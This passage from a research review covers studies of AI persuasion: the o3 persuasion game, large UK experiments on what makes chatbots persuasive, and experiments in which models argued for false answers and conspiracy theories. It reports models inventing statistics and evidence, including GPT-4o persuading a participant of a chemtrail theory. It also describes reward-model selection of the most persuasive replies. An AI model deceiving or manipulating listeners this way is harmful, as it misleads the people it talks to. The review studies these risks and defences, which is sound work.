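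That 2% is probably too low. The bot relied on GPT-4o to recognise which facts a message contained, and in a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed something. In live games, the bot repeated each fact it had registered, so a persuader could notice a miss and try again. Persuaders talking to a person had no such signal, and no reason to continue once that person had agreed. Still, these problems can't explain the whole gap between 2% and 51%.

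Some of the gap comes from ties. When two proposals were worth the same, the bot kept its original choice, but a person might give way to the persuader. In the role-play games, listeners made the same choice as the bot would have 61% of the time and an equally good choice another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's once all the facts were counted. So people's decisions were reasonable, but they rarely found the best proposal. Their bonuses averaged nine cents, although each game offered a dollar for choosing it.

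o3 revealed about twice as many facts as humans did, and Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. But in their statistical analysis, the number of facts revealed had no clear relationship with success. The game is a poor test of whether volume persuades, since it contains only nine facts and chatbots can make many more claims than that in ordinary political conversations.

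The published conversations suggest another explanation for o3's success, which is that it invented evidence. In one game about ocean energy, a listener said that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 replied that reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, and later that coastal incomes would rise by 12% in five years. The game tells persuaders only whether a proposal raises or lowers each outcome, so o3 made these figures up. Under the definitions given earlier, this is deception and therefore manipulation. Moore and colleagues do not count invented claims, so it is unknown how much they contributed to o3's success.

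In the same conversation, o3 paid attention to the listener and built its case around the oceans as soon as the listener mentioned them. Adapting to what someone has just said takes less planning than finding out what they have not said, but it is still a way of arguing from the audience's beliefs. The experiments show that o3 could persuade people without drawing out their views, but not that it would have persuaded them equally well if it had ignored them.

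Knowing more about the listener may also have helped o3. When it could see the listener's values, its success rate rose from 51% to 66% in the role-play games and from 43% to 94% in the games where listeners used their own values. The first rise could be due to chance, and the second was no longer statistically significant when the excluded games were added back. The benefit is plausible but uncertain, as it was for personal data in the GPT-4 debates.

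### Would a different prompt or a newer model do better?

o3's failure against the bot may not mean that it lacks theory of mind. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect trouble with planning over several turns, or with a conversation partner who breaks the usual rules. People normally offer relevant information without being asked, and language models learn from text written by people. A model may have had little reason to learn how to question someone who volunteers nothing.

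*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting made a large difference to how often o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, won the first version of the game. When the bot's values were hidden, the model normally won about 20% of games. Suggesting that it ask about the bot's preferences did not help much, but showing it an example of a successful game raised its win rate to 60%. When the researchers made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%, about as often as when it could see the bot's values from the start.

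The team ran only 20 games of each variant, and used o1-preview rather than o3, but the results suggest that the model could use the answers well and that its main failure was not asking the questions. Anyone building a persuasive chatbot could fix that with a few lines of instructions. The result against the bot is therefore better evidence of o3's default behavior than of its ability.

OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the game with a newer model. The closest test is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), in which six models had to give fictional characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room by letting him see her go in, sending him away and then moving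 her. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, who had first passed two easy tasks.

Every model, like the humans, was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. In 74 of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 created the beliefs but got a question about them wrong, and in 62 it answered the questions correctly but failed to create the beliefs. Its answers about the stories were therefore a poor predictor of whether it could create false beliefs as a participant.

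GPT-5's result shows progress in planning what others will believe, but it doesn't show whether newer models ask better questions. The characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs depended only on what they had seen, so the model never had to find out what anyone thought. In that respect, the task resembles the version of the persuasion game with the values shown, which o3 already played well.

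### A model of how a listener's beliefs are linked

A persuader could also use a separate model of the listener. Jared Moore, who led the work on the game, has helped build one with other colleagues. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) starts from conversations in which GPT-5 tried to change people's minds and was allowed to lie. People rated their agreement again after each of its messages.

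In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, 44 people moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's side and 40 moved an average of 44 points. The second group moved mostly at the beginning, then drifted partway back. An average persuasive effect can hide this kind of split. However, the researchers had set their method to find two groups, so people may vary gradually instead of falling into two distinct groups. In a smaller set of conversations, and in a reanalysis of Salvi and colleagues' debates, people moved less when persuaders stressed their own credibility. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear relationship with persuasion.

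The model of the listener is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked beliefs in which changing one belief changes the probability of the others. The researchers built networks for 27 debating topics. For each topic, a language model proposed four beliefs that might explain why people disagree. One of the beliefs for social media was that constant scrolling shortens attention spans. A second language model estimated how likely a random American adult was to hold each combination of beliefs, and the researchers calculated the strength of the links from those estimates rather than from survey data.

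When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into as many as five claims and judges which beliefs each one bears on. If a claim supports a belief that helps the persuader's case, the network multiplies the odds of that belief by

1 + *φru*/3.

Here *r* is the claim's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and *u* is how clearly the claim supports the persuader's side, up to 1. The rhetorical force *φ* depends on whether this listener responds to logic, emotion or authority. After the update, a language model writes the listener's reply.

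Suppose a clear claim (*u* = 1) has a relevance of 0.9 and a force of 1. It multiplies the odds of the belief by 1.3, which raises a belief of 50% to about 57%. Suppose the listener would also give the main proposition a 66% chance if they were sure this belief was true and a 34% chance if they were sure it was false. The claim then raises agreement with the proposition from 50% to only 52%, and repeating it can never raise agreement above 66%. To go further, the persuader has to change a different belief, which fits the evidence from r/ChangeMyView that variety matters more than repetition.

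### How well it matches people, and what a persuader could do with it

GPT-5.4 rated how human the listener seemed in 50 conversations with each kind of listener. The model's simulated listeners scored 81 out of 100, about the same as real people, who scored 80. An ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65, and describing the linked beliefs to it did not improve its score.

A harder test is to predict individual people's final beliefs. The researchers gave the simulated listeners the same starting beliefs as real participants and compared their final beliefs. The network's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the ordinary language model's by 14.5. Predicting each participant's final beliefs from those of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1. These differences are too small to show that the network predicts individuals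 better, and the test covered only the topic of social media.

The network's clearest advantage is that it is harder to fool. The researchers created a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the listener moved more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network moved more in response to the arguments. The repetitive persuader ranked last of six when the network was the listener, but first or second when ordinary models were, ahead of several of the strongest models of early 2026. Like Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that ordinary language models are poor stand-ins for a human audience.

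With an accurate network, a persuader could find the belief that most affects whether the listener agrees with the proposition. The researchers already make a similar calculation to measure how hard a listener is to convince. They change each belief slightly and find the one that shifts agreement most. A persuader could ask questions to learn where the listener stands, then aim its arguments at the most influential belief. This would supply the planning that o3 lacked against the bot. Moore and colleagues warn that faithful simulations of listeners could help people optimise manipulation as well as detect it.

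Other researchers have already trained persuaders using simulated listeners or predictions about listeners. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) taught a small model to consider likely objections and gave it a separate component that estimated how far the listener agreed with each one. The model outperformed the much larger GPT-4o by a relative 39%. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arguments from historical criminal trials. Practising on simulated listeners with various human biases, instead of only on perfectly rational ones, increased the average change in belief by 2.5 to 12%.

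Both teams measured these gains on AI listeners. Repetition alone can sway ordinary language models, so a persuader that has learned to sway them may have learned little about persuading people.

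## The 77,000-person study of what makes chatbots persuasive

Studies with real people are a better guide to persuasion than simulations, but they need many participants to tell one method from another. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied about 91,000 persuasive conversations between language models and British adults, in three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. The study had 42,357 different participants. The usual figure of 77,000 counts people once for each experiment they joined.

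Each participant received one of 707 political positions, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale, wrote their reasons, and then talked to one of 19 models. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats or working from home. The researchers disclosed in the consent form that participants might talk to an AI, but they told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

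The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and information about the listener to see which most affected how persuasive it was. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

### Larger models

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shifted people's views by about 1 point, and the largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, shifted them by almost 9. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1).

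Companies also adjust their models after this main training, and this post-training can hide the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models the same post-training on ordinary conversation. Ten times as much computation added 1.8 points among these models, but only 0.3 (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. Averaged over every condition in that experiment, the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training made the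 newer version more persuasive.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training to make the models more persuasive. In one, supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's work. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the person's opinion had changed, and made partial transcripts of each, one ending after every exchange. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the person's final opinion from a partial transcript. To stop it from learning accidental patterns, they also trained it to predict what the person would say next, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs-up,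 and how the person would rate the conversation.

In a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 replies to each message. The reward model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. An average conversation had seven replies, so the model wrote about 84 drafts for it.

On the open models, using a reward model added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. The small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a 51% gain that made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, and its owner can remove any safeguards. But this method also requires a good reward model, and the one used here was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of real reactions.

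The method added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too alike. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring one is

1.63 × *ρ* × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the drafts' persuasiveness and *ρ* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the truth. The 1.63 is how many standard deviations the best of 12 random draws lies above the average. With 20 drafts, the number used in the third experiment, it rises only to 1.87. Writing more drafts therefore helps little if they all make much the same case. The researchers had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instruction, so choosing between different strategies might have produced a larger gain.

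### Facts against stories, values and listening

In most conversations, the model followed one of eight instructions chosen at random. The table shows how each instruction performed compared with the basic one. It also gives the claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. The effects are averages across all three experiments, with a margin of error of about 0.45 points. The claim counts come from the third experiment, which used only companies' own models.

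| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect compared with basic (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
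| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell moving stories about individuals | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the listener's moral values and appeal to them | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and listen before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which depend most on what the person already thinks, did worse than no strategy. One likely reason is that the instructions for both strategies told the model to begin by exploring the person's views, and a model that uses three of its seven replies to ask questions has only four left for arguments. People may also value being listened to less when the listener is a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their results concern these techniques as language models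 carried them out, not as human canvassers use them.

Storytelling did no better than the basic instruction even though it invited deception. The researchers told the model to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online, which it could do only by inventing that person.

Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness among all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the claim counts with participants' answers to whether they had "learned a lot".

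This is good evidence that informative conversations persuade better, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the cause. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not the number of claims, and the information instruction changed more than that number. It told the model to focus on facts the listener probably didn't know, cite studies, and correct common misconceptions. Novelty could therefore explain part of its success, as it might for replies on r/ChangeMyView. The norms instruction shows that quantity isn't enough. In the third experiment, it led models to make almost three times as many claims as the basic instruction did, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive, which suggests that twelve statistics about what other people think persuade less than a few about the policy.

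Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. When GPT-4o argued about the wider set of issues in the first experiment, the information instruction added about 6 claims and 2.7 points, or 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added 17 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. The experiments used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the drop would fit with listeners running out of attention or later claims repeating earlier ones.

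Results from newer models raise a larger doubt. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction on seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, the instruction increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 21 for a plain instruction to persuade. Both instructions increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14 points. With GPT-4.1, the information instruction clearly did worse, at 13 points against 17. Across both experiments, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

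These figures count people who switched to the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable with movements on a 0–100 scale. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being told to, so the instruction would add little. But that wouldn't explain why the instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Chen and colleagues covered two issues, while the British experiments covered 707, so the advantage of facts over other strategies probably holds in general. But telling a model to use facts is no longer a reliable way to make it more persuasive.

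Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that if rapid access to facts makes AI persuasive, it should be able to out-persuade even skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it does.

### Knowing the listener in advance

Personalisation added 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5 points. The researchers tried three methods: putting personal information in the model's instructions, fine-tuning the model on personalised conversations, and giving the information to the reward model that chose replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point.

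The models received more information about participants than the GPT-4 debaters did. In the first experiment, they received each participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the later experiments, they also received age, gender, education, party and several other facts. This weakens the argument that earlier studies found little effect from personalization because demographic facts poorly predict what people think.

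The experiments measured the benefit of telling a model the listener's reasons at the start of the conversation. Models that weren't told could still learn those reasons during the conversation and respond to them, so the small effect doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

### What a conversation adds, and what remains after a month

Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved participants 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues had found no advantage for conversation, but their experiments were smaller and used an older model. A nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a short message, so part of the advantage may come from length rather than interaction.

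The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. They report that between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, which is a long time for nine minutes of chat to matter. Their supplementary tables add a less expected result:

| GPT-4o | Effect straight afterwards | Effect after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

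After one month, the conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared. The margins of error are about 1 point for the conversation and 1.5 for the message, so a modest difference could remain. But these results are not evidence that a conversation has a more lasting effect than a short written message.

Hackenburg and colleagues also paid people to take part in the experiments. They are unsure how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI in their own time.

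### More claims, and more false ones

To check the models' facts, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. In total, 81% of the claims were rated accurate.

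Models were less accurate when given the information instruction, even though it included a request for real evidence. The table compares this instruction with the other seven in the third experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation, information | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information | Effect, other instructions | Effect, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 11 | 90% | 84% | 8.5 | 10.4 |
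| GPT-4.5 | 22 | 82% | 72% | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 28 | 78% | 62% | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35 | 73% | 45% | 9.0 | 11.8 |

Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without a clear gain in persuasion. Size was the exception, as larger open models with identical post-training were both more persuasive and more accurate.

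The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if all these factors were optimized together. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the combinations of AI model, training, instruction and personal data predicted to persuade best. These conversations shifted participants' views by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

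### Whether false claims persuade better

The table gives some reason to doubt that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. Under the information instruction, Grok-3 made the most claims and more than half of them were inaccurate, but it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. With the ordinary information instruction, about three-quarters of the model's claims were accurate. The new instruction lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and did not detectably increase persuasion (the effect changed by −0.7 points, interval −1.7 to 0.3). This is a weak test of how well lies persuade, because the model made only slightly more inaccurate claims.

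The researchers also compared all their conditions statistically. Once they held the total number of claims constant, they found no experiment in which conditions with more inaccurate claims were significantly more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is probably a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave a simple explanation to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and fill the gap with worse ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests the same in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

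This explanation fits the evidence but is less reassuring than it sounds. Holding the total number of claims constant means that each added false claim replaces a true one. If listeners found the two equally convincing, the swap would make no difference, and the researchers would still find no advantage for false claims. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that falsehoods persuade better than facts, but not that they persuade just as well.

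### Good news for human reason?

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes these findings. The models did best by offering evidence, while storytelling, moral reframing and personal data added little or nothing. Many people had feared that AI would discover psychological tricks that bypass people's judgement. He thinks language models change minds the way people always have, by citing evidence and making arguments, but that the number of conversations they can hold is new.

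Stafford acknowledges that evidence can be false. He compares the models' by-product inaccuracy to bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is speech chosen for its effect without regard to its truth. But he thinks several things will limit the damage. People usually hear from the other side too, especially during an election. They will also drift back toward their original view because of the beliefs and experiences behind it. And if models spread falsehoods, people will trust them less. He argues that books full of lies have existed for centuries and that societies have developed ways to deal with them. In the long run, he thinks the advantage should go to whoever has the case that best fits the truth.

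The reply is that participants responded to what looked like evidence. Someone who hears 22 claims in nine minutes gets a new one about every 25 seconds and can't look up many of them. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) points out that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Even the careful listeners in Mercier and Sperber's theory have to rely on trust when they can't check a statistic.

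Even true claims can mislead when one side selects them. Twenty facts in favour of a policy can seem like a strong case even when a model instructed to oppose it could have produced twenty against it just as quickly. A listener who knew this would still weigh each fact, but would learn nothing from how many there were. Participants did not know which side the model had been told to argue. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue both for and against the same policies, always against the participant's own view, and found that their results largely held in both directions. If facts can move people either way on the same question, being moved by them doesn't bring people closer to the right answer.

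Stafford would answer that both sides will have such models. That may cancel out the effects on public opinion, but only if people hear from both. His argument about trust has some experimental support. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings also help people resist persuasion. The general warning explained that models can present information selectively and that someone can prompt them to persuade.

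But listeners in these experiments discounted what the AI said because someone had warned them, not because they had caught it in a mistake. In the bias experiment, ChatGPT was correcting people's false beliefs, so the loss of trust made them less likely to accept the truth. Stafford expects trust to follow accuracy, but that requires people to find out which claims were wrong. Critics can read a dishonest book and warn others about it, whereas a chatbot makes its claims in a private conversation and may never repeat them.

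Stafford is right that people in these experiments were more open to information than to techniques aimed at their values or feelings. This is evidence against the view that facts don't change political opinions. He also concludes that the truth will have an advantage, but this conclusion needs evidence that listeners give less weight to false claims than to true ones, which these experiments do not provide.

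When a reward model guides the chatbot, the transcript reads like someone giving reasons for a position. The listener can inspect each reason and reject it, as rational persuasion requires. But the system chose each reply from 12 drafts because it predicted that this one would move this listener furthest, given everything they had said so far. It did not score the drafts for truth or strength of evidence. This is a very thorough form of arguing from the audience's beliefs, even when the system has no personal data and the reply contains only statistics. The transcript would not reveal the selection because it leaves out the rejected drafts.

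## The same AI arguing for true and false answers

To test whether listeners give false claims less weight than true ones, researchers need questions with known answers and a persuader that argues sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. If listeners do give false claims less weight, the same persuader should be more convincing when it argues for the right answer.

### A quiz with money at stake

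Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a test of this kind with 1,242 people, 888 of them quiz-takers. The quiz-takers answered ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for right answers. About a fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

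For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct answers when persuader was right | Correct answers when persuader was wrong |
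|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% | 78% | 62% |

People who worked alone got 70% right. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions, and its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (10 points, interval 6 to 15) than for the right one (3.5 points, interval 1 to 6). Following a truthful persuader should mean answering correctly, but the first and third columns differ by about seven points. This may be because the questions included forecasts, whose answers nobody knew at the time.

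Claude raised quiz-takers' accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a wrong one. People who already get 70% right have more room to fall than to rise, so the larger drop doesn't show that people are easier to mislead than to inform. Measured in odds, the two effects are almost the same size, since Claude doubled the odds of a correct answer in the first case and roughly halved them in the second. It argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so the quiz-takers it tried to persuade averaged about 69%, no better than people working alone.

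A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, an open model from China. It raised participants' accuracy by 8 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. It misled people more often than the humans in the first experiment had on the same types of question (35% against 28%), but was not clearly better at steering them to right answers. Liu and colleagues recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so this comparison with humans is less reliable than the one for Claude.

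### Losing trust in a partner who is often wrong

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz from about 13 points to about 4, falling by about one point per question. The humans were as persuasive on the last question as on the first. Most of Claude's decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer.

Quiz-takers may have trusted Claude less after noticing it argue for a wrong answer. Some remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After this happened, people followed Claude 60% of the time, compared with 73% before. Human persuaders showed no similar drop, which suggests that Claude's drop wasn't just due to knowledgeable people being more likely both to catch a persuader and to disagree with it anyway. Alternatively, people may have tired of Claude's style, which was more formulaic than the humans'.

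This gives some support to Stafford's expectation that people will trust AI less if it spreads falsehoods. But falsehoods were unusually easy to notice in the quiz, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time and people already knew many of the answers. In the later contests with champion debaters, listeners failed to spot false claims.

### Did Claude win by sounding certain?

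Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. It also hedged less and used more "maximizers" such as "absolutely" and "completely". Liu and colleagues suggest that this confident tone helps explain Claude's success, since people tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

The researchers estimated that conviction played a modest role in Claude's advantage of about 8 points. They used a statistical model to divide that advantage among several features of its messages, attributing 1.4 points to maximizers and 4.8 to length. Only the estimate for maximizers is clearly different from zero, but length could still matter more. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive. The researchers also did not vary the wording themselves, so maximizers may accompany something else that persuades people. The explanation was later tested in the contests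 with champion debaters.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People lose little by giving up a trivia answer, but many hold on to conspiracy theories for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

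Each participant first explained why they believed the theory, and the prompt instructed the model to persuade them "based on their own reasoning", so the chatbot could respond to their specific points. It responded with facts. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways and found that the effect persisted under most of them.

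Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when few facts were available. They ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an active control group, conversations with the model reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases, while a static list of the known facts reduced it by about one point. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. The conversations had mixed effects on later conspiracy beliefs. For example, the Kirk conversations did not detectably change what people believed about a church shooting a few weeks later.

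By June 2026, the journal *Science* had attached a formal warning to the 2024 paper because of problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* corrected results, which they say match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal began evaluating them. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The main result looks sound, though some figures may change.

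### How committed believers resisted

Although the average reduction was a fifth, many people were unmoved. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed the published conversations from the 2024 study and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance played a central role for the people most invested in a theory. In many of their examples, people rejected the chatbot itself. Some treated it as gullible, including one who wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others objected that liberals had programmed it, and some refused to argue with a computer.

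A believer who thinks the authorities are part of the plot has little reason to accept evidence from them. In Walton's terms, the chatbot was using premises that the believer had not granted, so more facts of the same kind are unlikely to help.

Wardle and colleagues warn that a frustrating conversation could strengthen a belief, although researchers disagree about how often this happens. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had a somewhat larger effect on people who began with stronger beliefs. How much a chatbot persuades someone may depend more on their opinion of AI than on how firmly they hold the belief.

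### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then instructed a model to argue either for the theory or against it. In three of the experiments, they also allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

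Participants started close to the middle of the scale, at 55 out of 100 in the first experiment, so their belief had nearly as much room to rise as to fall, which makes this a fairer comparison than the quiz. The table shows the average change in belief, in points. There was no control group, but similar earlier studies found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
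|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Its debunking reduced belief by 22% in the first experiment, about as much as GPT-4 Turbo's did in 2024. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

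In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for the theory moved only 7% that far, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. GPT-4o could persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it less often made them firm believers.

Among the newer models, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least, while Claude made about half as many and raised it the most. The 77,000-person study found a similar mismatch between inaccuracy and persuasiveness across models. Because the models differ in other ways too, the comparison can't show how persuasive one of them would be if it made fewer false claims.

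GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly did not follow the instruction to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 16%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Only 4% of its claims in these conversations were false.

### Holding the model to true statements

The third experiment changed only the instructions, telling standard GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments whichever side it was on. This barely affected its debunking, but it cut the increase in belief from about 12 points to under 5.

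There were two reasons, which contributed about equally. The model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it drifted into arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only about two-thirds of its earlier effect.

This result seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that permission to lie did not make a model more persuasive. The subject matter may explain the difference. A persuader can find plenty of true facts on either side of most political questions, so lying adds little. But few good facts support the idea that the moon landing was a hoax, so a persuader who can't invent any has a weaker case. This restriction gives the true side an advantage even if listeners never detect a lie.

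The limit is only partial, because a model can mislead with true statements. Even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief in the theory, by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 when the model was told to be truthful. The model emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and point out that a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss it.

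Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and a new chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, ending slightly below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. The correction came immediately, from a chatbot with the full transcript, and those conditions would be rare outside an experiment.

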